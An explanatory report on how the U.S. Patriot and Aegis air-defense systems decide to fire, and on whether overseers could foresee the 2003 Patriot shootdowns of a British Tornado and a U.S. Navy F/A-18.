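# Can overseers know what will trigger an autonomous system to act?

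## What makes an air-defense system fire?

An air-defense system uses radars, computers and missile launchers to find aircraft and missiles in flight and shoot down the hostile ones. The United States has operated two well-known systems since the 1980s, the Army's Patriot, which travels on trucks and trailers, and the Navy's Aegis, which is carried on warships. Both can launch a missile without a person's approval if the crew has chosen a setting that permits it. The crew then watches the displays, and an engagement goes ahead unless someone stops it.

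It is hard to do that job well without some idea beforehand of what will make the system act. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), a general manual on air and missile defense, describes an environment of "compressed detection-to-engagement timelines, congested airspace, and ambiguous air pictures". Patriot can be set to delay an automatic launch by zero to thirty seconds so that operators can review it. An operator who only then starts to work out why the computer has marked a track as hostile will probably finish too late. Commanders are in a harder position because they choose the settings before any particular aircraft has appeared. Developers, testers and regulators decide earlier still. All of these people are overseers, meaning that they have the authority and the duty to supervise the system.

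Patriot is a fairly favorable case for overseers because engineers wrote down the rules that set its trigger conditions, the combinations of inputs and settings that make it act. In some newer systems, these conditions come from training on data. Somebody once knew exactly what Patriot's rules were, but may not have known which situations would make it fire.

### Rule, scope and system state

A floodlight with a motion sensor above a back door comes on when something warm moves in front of it after dark. An owner who has read this rule on the box may still be surprised when a fox or warm air from the tumble dryer turns the light on at two in the morning. Both fall within the rule's scope, which is all the real situations that satisfy it, whether or not its designers had them in mind. On another night, the light might stay off when a burglar comes because someone left the switch off or because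 a new street lamp makes the light sensor register daylight. In that case, the owner didn't know the system state, which is the current mode, the settings, and the condition of the sensors and connections on which the rule's effect depends.

The floodlight's owner needs to read its rule only once. The owner has to learn its scope by watching what passes through the garden. The floodlight's state changes from day to day, so the owner has to keep checking it. Patriot has a long chain of rules instead of one, and the outcome of nearly every rule depends on something that a crew or headquarters set earlier.

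### From a radar return to a track

The fullest public account of that chain is the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for crews, which the Army later cleared for release. It predates the upgrades that gave Patriot a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles, so it describes a weapon meant mainly to shoot down aircraft. Details will have changed since, but the outline was the same in 2000, when the Army handbook *FM 44-100-2* gave a shorter version of the sequence.

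A firing battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a control van with two operators at consoles. Normally six batteries report to a battalion control van, which has no radar and combines the batteries' radar data. The battery's radar antenna stays still while the computer steers the beam electronically across an assigned sector. When the returns from an object are steady enough, the software opens a track, its record of one moving object, and updates it with each new reading. The battery passes the track to the battalion, which compares it with tracks from other batteries and sends back any identity and history that other units have established. A battery whose data link is down does not receive that history.

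### Classification: what kind of object?

The system next classifies the track, which means determining what kind of object it is. The 1987 sequence has no separate step for this. By 2000 the U.S. Army listed classification as one of the radar's functions, along with detection, identification and tracking, because Patriot by then had to tell aircraft from ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so they threaten the battery itself.

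Little is public about how the software makes these distinctions. The best description comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes an inquiry into the loss of one of two aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down by mistake in 2003. According to the inquiry, Patriot recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to a coded radio query. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they were based on the many different models available worldwide. An engineer might choose broad criteria because a battery could be deployed anywhere, and narrow criteria could miss a model that nobody had included. But broadening the criteria also makes them match more flight paths of other objects.

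Classification matters so much because a track that the software labels a ballistic missile leaves the crew much less time to respond than one labeled an aircraft, and in current practice it may also fall under a different firing mode.

### Identification: whose is it?

Identification is the judgment whether a track is friendly, hostile or unknown. In Patriot's automatic identification mode, as the U.S. Army described it in 1987, the software keeps a running score for each track. It adds points when the track meets a criterion for friendly behavior and subtracts points when the track meets a hostile one. The criteria are of four sorts:

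- **Location.** Before the battle the crew or the battalion marks out blocks of airspace as friendly origin, hostile origin, prohibited or restricted, and draws safe corridors for returning aircraft. A sudden appearance at close quarters, which the Army calls a pop-up, can also count against a track.
- **Speed.** The crew enters a "minimum safe velocity" as a friendly indicator.
- **Emissions.** Jamming signals can count as a hostile indication if the crew has authorized that criterion.
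- **IFF.** The letters stand for identification friend or foe, a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer.

The software recalculates each track's score every few seconds. A track with enough positive points is labeled an "assumed friend", and one with more is labeled a "friend". A track with enough negative points is labeled "hostile", and any track in between is "unknown". Crews cannot change the value of an individual criterion, but they can choose among three sets of values, designed for peacetime, increased alert and war.

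The choice of set can change an aircraft's label, as in this example with invented numbers (the real ones are secret). Suppose that a score of −50 or lower makes a track hostile, and that an aircraft emerges from a block marked as hostile origin and is jamming. If the peacetime set subtracts 20 points for each, the total is −40 and the aircraft is unknown. If the wartime set subtracts 30 for each, the total is −60 and the same behavior makes the aircraft hostile. An operator who knows every criterion but is mistaken about which set is active will predict the wrong label. The Army told neighboring batteries to use the same set because otherwise they might give one aircraft conflicting identities.

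Operators can overrule the score by pressing a switch for friend, hostile or unknown. But if an operator marks a track as unknown while automatic identification is running, the software removes the earlier identity and works out a new one from the score. A crew member who wanted the track left alone until its identity was certain might see the hostile label return.

### What an IFF reply proves, and what silence proves

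IFF is the most direct evidence in the score, but it identifies friends better than enemies. Its modes include Mode 1, an unencrypted military code; Mode 3, which civilian air traffic control also uses; and Mode 4, which is encrypted. A valid Mode 4 reply shows that the aircraft carries a working transponder loaded with the current secret code, which an enemy is unlikely to have. Patriot's software then labels the track a "true friend", even if an operator or a higher headquarters has marked it hostile. Operators cannot assign that label by hand. A Mode 3 reply is weaker evidence because any aircraft with an ordinary transponder might send one.

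An aircraft may fail to reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal for many reasons. It may be an enemy, or a friend whose transponder has failed, is switched off or holds yesterday's code. The fault may also lie with the interrogating unit. The British Ministry of Defence found problems with both aircraft and interrogator in 2003. Certain power failures in the Tornado's IFF might not show in the cockpit, and the Patriot battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, though its Mode 4 equipment worked.

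How much weight a system should give to a missing transponder reply also depends on how many friendly and enemy aircraft are in the air. If 1,000 friendly aircraft and five enemy ones cross a sector, and one in a hundred friendly transponders fails, about ten friendly aircraft and five enemy ones will be silent. About two-thirds of the silent aircraft will then be friendly, even though 99% of friendly aircraft reply.

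Military guidance differs on what to conclude when an aircraft doesn't give a correct IFF (identification friend or foe) reply. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-46* covers an interrogator that reports to its user by tones. A correct Mode 4 reply means a positive friend, a correct Mode 3 reply means a possible friend, and a wrong reply or none means only that the identity is unknown. If there is no tone at all, the equipment is broken or unconnected. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report on people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, quotes a 1991 Navy training manual's warning that the IFF equipment may well be malfunctioning. The Navy advised sending aircraft to look, but if time was short and no correct reply came, the crew had to assume an enemy.

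Patriot's missile classification also uses the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. Anti-radiation missiles never reply, so requiring silence doesn't rule out any of them. But the requirement also fails to rule out friendly aircraft with dead transponders, the aircraft that most need to be excluded.

### Ranking the threats and launching

Under the next rule, whether a track becomes a target depends on both its identity and the weapons control status, an order from higher headquarters that applies to the battery's whole area or to particular blocks within it. The entries below show when the 1987 software could engage automatically.

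| Weapons control status | Any kind of friend | Unknown | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | No | No | No, though an operator may engage by hand |
| Tight | No | No | Yes |
| Free | No | Yes | Yes |

The system defaults to "tight". Blocks can have a different status from their surroundings, so an unknown aircraft may go from ineligible to eligible within seconds by crossing a boundary that exists only in the computer.

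The software then checks whether an eligible track threatens a defended place. Crews enter these places, each with a priority from 1 to 8, and the battery itself is included only if someone enters it. For each threatened place, the software subtracts the interceptor's flight time from the time the target needs to get there. If a target is 60 seconds from an airfield and the interceptor needs 45, the crew has 15 seconds to launch in time to protect the airfield. The software queues targets by the priority of the place they threaten and moves those with less than ten seconds left up within their priority group. It checks the order every second.

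For each target in the queue, the software also predicts where an interceptor launched immediately would meet it. In automatic mode, the software launches an interceptor when three conditions are met: either the predicted kill probability is acceptable or defense of the site cannot be delayed, the radar has capacity to guide the missile, and the target has been on the operators' display for the review time they set.

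In a last check before launch, the software looks for any recent change, such as a cease-fire order or a new identity for the target, and sends a final IFF question. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the engagement, and a Mode 1 or Mode 3 reply puts it on hold. If the IFF equipment is unavailable, the software skips the question and continues to launch. The U.S. Army printed this rule in a manual that anyone can read, but whether a friendly aircraft gets a last chance to identify itself depends on whether the IFF equipment is working at the time.

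### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

In both of Patriot's engagement modes, the software finds, identifies and ranks targets in much the same way. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to press a switch to launch a missile. In automatic mode, the software launches missiles at the queued targets unless a person orders a hold, changes a target's identification or leaves automatic mode. The crew can still abort a missile after launch. The crudest way is to turn off the radar's transmissions, which destroys any missiles in flight and also makes the radar lose every target it was tracking.

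The two operators have different duties. One starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure that the battery does not engage friendly aircraft.

Even in semi-automatic mode, software can make part of the judgment. Identification has its own switch, separate from engagement, and the Army preferred to leave it on automatic because the software was faster and more consistent. A crew could therefore use semi-automatic engagement with automatic identification, in which case the operator approved each shot but the scoring rules had already labeled the target "hostile". Approval adds a real check only if the operator has other grounds for judging the label and the time to use them.

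A Patriot battery's launchers can be set to "ready" or "standby", and the battery cannot fire while they are on standby, even in automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that when a battery is in automatic mode and an eligible target is in the queue, an order to bring the launchers to ready amounts to an order to shoot. Such an order preceded the second of the 2003 shootdowns.

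The U.S. Army's guidance on which mode crews should use has changed several times, and the record is not entirely consistent. Hawley remembers that when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews to stay out of automatic mode. Three years later, the Army called automatic the preferred mode because it expected future battles to be intense. Perhaps the guidance changed in between, or perhaps different parts of the Army wanted different things; Hawley does describe a school of thought that favored automatic from the start. In its 1997 manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the Army told units to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode because there is very little time for decisions once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile.

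In later practice, the mode depends on the type of target. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that, under a more recent Army manual, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides whether to fire. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews can choose either mode and typically use automatic. This protects friendly aircraft as long as the software classifies them as aircraft. If it classifies one as a ballistic or anti-radiation missile, the system can fire on it in automatic mode, without a person deciding to.

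### How Aegis divides the same work

Aegis can do much the same things as Patriot, but its automation comes in separate pieces, which the Navy calls doctrines. A doctrine in this sense is a stored rule that the crew can switch on. Kahn and colleagues set the functions of the two systems side by side:

| Task | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies tracks | Manual identification | Manual identification |
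| Software questions aircraft by IFF | IFF doctrine, within a chosen geographic area | Part of automatic identification mode |
| Software labels tracks friend, unknown or hostile | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| Software removes false tracks, such as weather clutter, from the display | Drop-Track doctrine | No separate function listed |
| Software picks out threats and a person fires | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
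| Software fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

"SM" is the Standard Missile, which Aegis ships fire. A crew can activate the IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines one at a time or together. For example, they might automate IFF queries in one area but do all the labeling themselves. Patriot, by comparison, has a single automatic identification mode, though the crew shapes it through the blocks, corridors and point sets described above.

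Separate doctrines let overseers hand over only the tasks that suit the software, and a watch officer can tell something about what it will do from the name of the active doctrine. But separate doctrines also create more combinations that somebody has to keep in mind. Even with them, the bottom row of the table is the same for both systems. Under Auto-Special, as in Patriot's automatic mode, the system fires on a track that meets the set parameters without any further human action.

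Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems' functions using dated sources. They took the Patriot column from the 1987 manual and the Aegis column from the 1991 training manual and a 2003 naval thesis. The comparison cannot show whether the two systems would give the same label to the same aircraft. The systems are also used differently despite their similar functions. Several sailors take part in identifying a track in an Aegis engagement, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode, whereas the Army tended to let Patriot's automation run.

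### Why Patriot has an automatic mode

In the late 1970s or later, Hawley asked a systems engineer at the prime contractor where the control logic for Patriot's automatic mode had come from. The engineer said the designers had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down intercontinental ballistic missiles. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s, then gave it up as part of an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. The evidence for this origin is one remark that Hawley reported decades later, though the engineer was in a position to know.

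A person had to authorize Safeguard to start fighting, but after that the computer ran the battle almost alone. Hawley thinks this was a reasonable design for intercepting the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hardly anything friendly would have been there, so the rule for recognizing incoming warheads could be fairly loose without targeting many harmless objects. Mistakes would also have mattered less than usual, because holding fire against real warheads would have led to enormous losses, and commanders would have tolerated a very high level of risk.

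Patriot works lower down, where the sky also contains friendly jets, airliners, clutter and jamming, so the same style of logic has to handle many more situations that its designers did not intend it to cover. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The scoring example shows one source of this brittleness. An aircraft is unknown at −49 and hostile at −50, though the evidence hardly differs, and the software then treats the label as settled. A person might notice that the case is doubtful, but doubt has no effect in yes-or-no rules unless a programmer has provided for it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley 2007), an Army study of how the system's designers had dealt with its human operators, reports that a series of operational tests did reveal problems with misclassified tracks.

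Hawley's other complaint is that automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators can influence the logic while it runs. Judging by the 1987 manual, this seems slightly overstated. During a battle, operators can relabel a track, hold fire, close off a block of airspace, and even change the active point set. But most of these controls either stop an engagement or alter the rules for every track at once. None lets an operator mark the software's classification of a single track as doubtful and have the evidence reweighed with that in mind. An operator who has doubts has to override the system outright, in the seconds available.

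Automatic mode can still make sense in some settings, and Hawley does not argue otherwise. If many ballistic missiles arrived at once, people could not approve each shot fast enough. Hawley objects that the Army carried the mode over from Safeguard without thinking hard enough about how the two environments differed.

### What is public and what is secret

An outsider can learn much of Patriot's logic, including the order of the steps, the kinds of evidence in the identity score, the eligibility rules, how the queue works and the final IFF check, but not the numbers. In 1987 the U.S. Army used a secret companion manual for the point values, how they combine, and the factors that decide which of two batteries should fire. The 1997 manual also refers readers to a secret publication for the technical details of defense against ballistic missiles.

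Public information is most limited on how Patriot classifies targets. The British inquiry disclosed that flight profile and IFF silence both counted toward the label "anti-radiation missile", and that the criteria were too broad for the threat from Iraq. It did not publish the speeds, angles or margins. The US Army's inquiry reports on the shootdowns are secret, as Hawley notes. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, released only a summary of its study of Patriot's performance, and the full study is also secret.

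The point values are secret because an enemy pilot who knew them could fly so as to earn a friendly score. As a result, legislators and independent researchers can't work out from public documents whether a given flight would have counted as a missile. An officer with the right clearance can look up the values, but still has to find out which of the next day's friendly flights will count as missiles under them.

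More recent software is no easier for outsiders to examine. In 2018 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported on a version meant to improve combat identification and add Mode 5, a newer form of IFF, but it put the detailed test results in a classified report. A year earlier, DOT&E had recommended that the Army conduct a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target to validate its models and simulations. This suggests that even people with full access were relying on simulations for this class of target that no such flight test had yet confirmed.

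## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003?

Both shootdowns happened during the American-led invasion of Iraq. Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a U.S. Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado over Kuwait and killed its crew of two. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18C over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Defense Science Board (2005) explains in its public summary that Patriot batteries were used in the 2003 campaign to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They were not there to shoot down aircraft, but they engaged the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

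### The Tornado

The Tornado, tail number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 17,900 feet when the Patriot missile hit. The Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, had seen a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Their battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply, so they fired in self-defense.

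The Ministry of Defence lists eight contributory factors, the first being that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad. ZG710 met those criteria as it began its descent, while following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. Other aircraft following the same procedures presumably flew much the same profile, but a working transponder would have protected them. The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both ZG710's classification as a missile and the engagement. It also found that whoever wrote the return procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles would fly.

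Nobody on board knew that the transponder had failed. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 before engine start and found it working. A British air-defense unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft reported no fault, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. Yet investigators found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any query during the mission. They thought the most likely cause was a power failure of a kind that might not show in the cockpit. The crew could have followed a procedure for returning without IFF, but only if they had known about the failure.

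The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery and did not have the wider picture of the airspace. The investigators thought that a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. The poor connection may also explain why the battery lacked the Mode 1 codes that all coalition aircraft were using. It is doubtful that those codes would have saved ZG710, because if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft could not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

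The crew complied with the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may fire. Those rules allowed self-defense against an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed one. In practice, the crew's rule had the same scope as the software's, because any aircraft that the computer mislabeled as an anti-radiation missile became a lawful target for the crew. The inquiry criticized the rules for this weakness.

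Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 Army study gives less than ten seconds. Neither source specifies when the count starts. The longer figure might cover the whole period in which the crew could have fired in time, and the shorter one only the time left after some later step, but this is a guess. Hawley also uses his figure to illustrate how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, but Patriot had not identified the Tornado as a ballistic missile.

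The time available to the crew matters because the inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified Tornado ZG710 as its flight path changed. The aircraft matched the criteria during only part of its flight. A crew with a minute to decide could have spent some of it checking whether the classification changed, but with only ten seconds, waiting would have meant risking their lives on the classification being wrong. The Army had also trained them to engage early and trust the system.

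U.S. Central Command, which was responsible for American forces in the region, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British findings don't contradict this, but some friendly transponder was bound to fail eventually, so the criteria the British criticized explain more than the fault in one aircraft's wiring.

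### An F-16 attacks a Patriot battery

Between the two shootdowns, a U.S. Air Force F-16 mistakenly fired on an American Patriot battery. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reports that on March 25 the pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting the aircraft. The pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile system and fired at it in self-defense, hitting the battery. Here a person decided to fire, relying on an instrument that had correctly detected a radar tracking the jet.

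### The F/A-18 and the order to bring launchers to ready

After the loss of the Tornado, according to Hawley, the Army decided to leave its batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look at each target before anything could fire.

On April 2, a Patriot battalion was covering the Karbala Gap, a narrow stretch of the route to Baghdad where the Army feared missile attacks with chemical warheads. Two F/A-18Cs had finished a bombing mission over Baghdad and were flying south toward their aircraft carrier. CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the U.S. Navy, reports that an American E-3 radar plane was tracking both jets and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknowns, and it did not match its tracks to the E-3's.

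Then a ballistic-missile track appeared, with a predicted impact inside the area the battalion was defending. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's summary of what followed. One battery reported a missile to the battalion control van, which designated it as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected it and concluded it was coming their way. The agreement between the batteries made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

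Agreement between two Patriot batteries gave less reason for confidence than it seemed to, because both apply the same kind of classification logic and exchange tracks through the same van. Whatever misleads one may well mislead the other. The E-3 offered a separate view of the same sky, but nobody in the battalion connected it with the missile track.

The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from the battalion van, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley is certain that the director meant only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries under the director's command were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and already had an eligible target. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system fired.

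The standby procedure required a human decision before the system could fire automatically, but the order to bring the launchers to ready sounded like preparation. Its effect depended on a mode setting in a different vehicle. Blaming the procedure for the accident would be unfair, because the system could have fired even sooner if the launchers had already been at ready. The procedure gave the director a chance to stop and look, as intended, but the director did not realize that this was the last chance before launch.

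*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the most detailed account of those seconds. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had traveled with the battalion but left before the shootdown, so he relies on unnamed sources for the event itself. They told him that the predicted impact point was the position of Echo Battery, the unit that fired. Its crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had read the data. CNA also found that the operator gave the order without examining the track information.

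The other F/A-18 was nearly shot down too. Riggs's sources said that Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the jet's symbol change from unknown to ballistic missile. Alpha received orders to launch, but its officers waited to study the flight data and did not fire. They had more time because they were farther back. The next day, Echo's display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the battalion. Echo was authorized to fire in that situation, but its officers no longer trusted the system enough to do so.

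### Was the missile track a jet or nothing at all?

Published accounts agree that there was no Iraqi missile. They disagree about what the operators were looking at.

| Question | Central Command, as reported by The Washington Post | CNA | Hawley in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the missile track? | The jet, mistaken for a missile | The lead jet, misclassified by the system | A false track caused by radar interference |
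| What was the last order? | To launch two missiles | To switch the firing units to "operate" | To bring launchers to "ready", with no intention to fire |
| Why did the interceptor hit the jet? | The jet was the target | The jet was the target | The interceptor found no missile and homed in on the jet |

The PAC-3, a newer Patriot interceptor, destroys its target by colliding with it. As it nears the predicted meeting point, it turns on its own seeker. According to Hawley, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

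There is good evidence that false tracks were common. In Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs saw missile symbols appear on the battalion's screens when there was no missile. According to an internal Army briefing posted online by mistake, a battery in Jordan had similar trouble, and the units in Kuwait never heard about it. Central Command left open how Patriot could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. A false track would explain this because, if Hawley is right, the jet never had to resemble a missile.

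Other details fit a mislabeled jet better. Riggs's sources said that this symbol looked unlike any earlier false track and that several batteries were tracking it. The battalion's display showed one ballistic missile and one unknown, which is what two jets would produce if one had the wrong label. Two jets and a false track should have produced three symbols, unless the radar saw the two jets as one object. The change in the second jet's symbol also suggests that Patriot was mislabeling real aircraft that night. Hawley himself wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the F/A-18, though he may have been simplifying or may have learned more afterward. The public evidence seems to favor a mislabeled jet, but only slightly, because so much of it comes from anonymous sources.

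The identity of the mislabeled jet is unclear. CNA calls it the lead aircraft, but Riggs and CBS News both describe White as flying with a lead pilot who survived. CNA may be using "lead" loosely.

It may be impossible to settle these questions now. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working. The Defense Science Board, which had access to secret material, wrote about the 2003 incidents as a group that there was often too little data to establish their exact causes. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish a summary, partly because its commander had asked for a review of the findings. Its spokeswoman did not know what the review had concluded. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action, though an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the tactical director.

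What overseers would have needed to know depends on which explanation is correct. If the system mislabeled a jet, they did not understand which flight paths satisfied the rule for ballistic missiles, and knowing this could have helped. If interference created the track, they were wrong about the state of the system. The rule may then have worked as written on a false input, and studying friendly flight paths would not have predicted the shot. The IFF safeguard would also have failed for a different reason than a broken transponder, because there would have been no aircraft at the false track's position to reply.

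### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board considered the two shootdowns and the F-16 incident together and identified three general shortfalls.

- **IFF.** Mode 4 "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the board was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.
- **Shared awareness.** People tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and radar planes routinely exchanged and matched their tracks. In fact the communication links and the means of matching tracks were not there, and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".
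- **Operating philosophy.** Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, in which operators would need to trust largely automatic operation. They were a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The Tornado's loss involved all three factors. The F/A-18's loss clearly involved the lack of shared awareness and the reliance on automatic operation, but IFF's role is less certain because CNA, Hawley and The Washington Post do not report whether the jet's transponder answered a query.

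The board recommended fixing Mode 4, improving the links between air-defense systems, giving operators more control over major actions, and creating safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. CNA makes a related point about the F/A-18: planners had decided not to set up such corridors, and that decision shaped the outcome long before the engagement. A corridor can keep friendly aircraft away from the places and flight paths where a software error is likely to be fatal, without requiring a crew to recognize the error within seconds. But ZG710 was following published return procedures when a Patriot missile hit it. A corridor helps only if the people who draw it know where the batteries are and how their software will classify an aircraft flying along it.

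### One loss in 20,500 sorties, or 18% of engagements

Patriot's record in 2003 looks excellent when measured per sortie but alarming when measured per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or one for about every 20,500 sorties. It also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage. The board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Hawley counts the nine missiles and two aircraft as 11 engagements, so 18% were against friendly aircraft, a rate he calls unacceptable.

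A pilot about to take off would care most about the first figure, but a crew looking at a missile symbol needs something closer to the second, because it has to judge how often such a symbol is wrong. As with a missing IFF reply, how often it is wrong depends partly on how many friends and enemies are in the sky.

Suppose, for illustration, that Patriot mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties and never misses a real missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise 4.1 false alarms on average. With nine real missiles, that makes 13.1 alarms, so 31% of alarms would be false even though the software handles 9,999 of every 10,000 flights correctly. The table shows how that share changes if the software or the war is different.

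| Assumption | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error per 10,000 sorties, as above | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| Software ten times as accurate | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |
| Original software, 900 enemy missiles | 4.1 | 900 | 0.5% |

The software is no better in the last row than in the first, but a crew that trusted it there would almost always be right. That row represents a heavy attack, the situation in which Patriot's operating philosophy made sense. In 2003, friendly aircraft flew more than 4,500 sorties for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Even someone who knew every classification rule would have needed that ratio to work out how far to trust an alarm.

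The real false-alarm rate was probably much worse than one in 10,000. Riggs writes of hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If there were even 200, alongside nine real missiles, about 96% of missile tracks were false. Riggs's count has not been officially confirmed, and many of the false tracks matched no aircraft. CBS News reports that the computers usually corrected such mistakes themselves. In most of the remaining cases the crew evidently held fire, so the 18% figure measures the errors that got past both the software and the people.

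The figure also combines two labels with different results. By Hawley's count, U.S. batteries engaged ten tracks as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were ballistic missiles. They engaged only one track as an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. One case is too few to give a reliable error rate, but it supports the British view that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too loose for the threat from Iraq.

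Some accounts, including one from CBS News, count 12 engagements instead of 11. CBS says that three of them involved "our own planes", which would raise the share involving friendly aircraft to 25%. The extra one is the F-16 incident, in which Patriot's radar was tracking the jet, but the battery fired nothing and was itself the target. So 11 is the better count of the times that Patriot fired.

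## Did Patriot crews know what would make the system fire?

Patriot crews knew roughly how the system chose its targets, but they generally believed that it would not mistake an aircraft for a missile, even though Army testers had already seen it do so. The fullest account of how this came about is from the Patriot Vigilance project. The Army Research Laboratory began the project in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, Texas, home of the Army's air-defense school. Official inquiries had already reconstructed the two shootdowns, but Vane wanted to know how the air-defense branch had reached a point where such incidents were, in Hawley's words, "almost inevitable".

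Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and fall reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. Much of what is public about the crews' knowledge comes from this project, so it depends heavily on Hawley, who had warned the Army about Patriot's automation a decade before the war and was hardly neutral. The Army's board of inquiry and the Pentagon's test director agreed with him at least that crew training was weak.

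### What the designers left to the crew

The project traced the shootdowns to what Hawley calls "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators. In Patriot, the operators' tasks included noticing when the software had mislabeled a track. Hawley found that designers and testers had paid little attention to what these leftover tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train people to do them, or how reliable the computer and crew would be together.

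Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) point out in *The Human Side of Automation* that a person monitoring a computer for mistakes has to know what the system ought to be doing, which takes a high level of expertise. Monitoring also takes sustained attention. Vane described a Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley, Mares and Giammanco cite research in which even motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it.

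Designers also misjudged how crews would use the system. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes a case from the 1991 Gulf War. A timing error made Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave the correction low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long periods without restarting it. One crew did, and Patriot failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

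### What the tests had shown

Patriot had misclassified tracks in operational tests before 2003, in which soldiers run the equipment under conditions meant to resemble combat. Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons whom Ding quotes, says testers had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, as it did when it killed the Tornado's crew, but nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operator training.

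The Army also knew that many friendly aircraft failed to identify themselves. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on a briefing by the Army's lessons-learned center, which said that exercises and tests in the Middle East had shown that too few aircraft were positively identified, and that some transponders had jammed because too many units were querying them at once. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, said that joint tests in the early 1990s had already found communications problems in telling friend from foe.

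Someone who combined these findings could have predicted the kind of accident that happened over Kuwait, in which a friendly aircraft flew like a missile and did not answer an identification query, but there is no public evidence that anyone did predict it.

According to Hawley, the Army also assumed, without testing it, that operators would compensate for the known classification problems. A test could have shown crews friendly aircraft marked with missile symbols and counted how often they held fire. But the Army's test planners treated soldier performance as a support issue, separate from system performance. Testers wanted to cover it mostly with questionnaires, which were unlikely to reveal faults that operators had never heard of.

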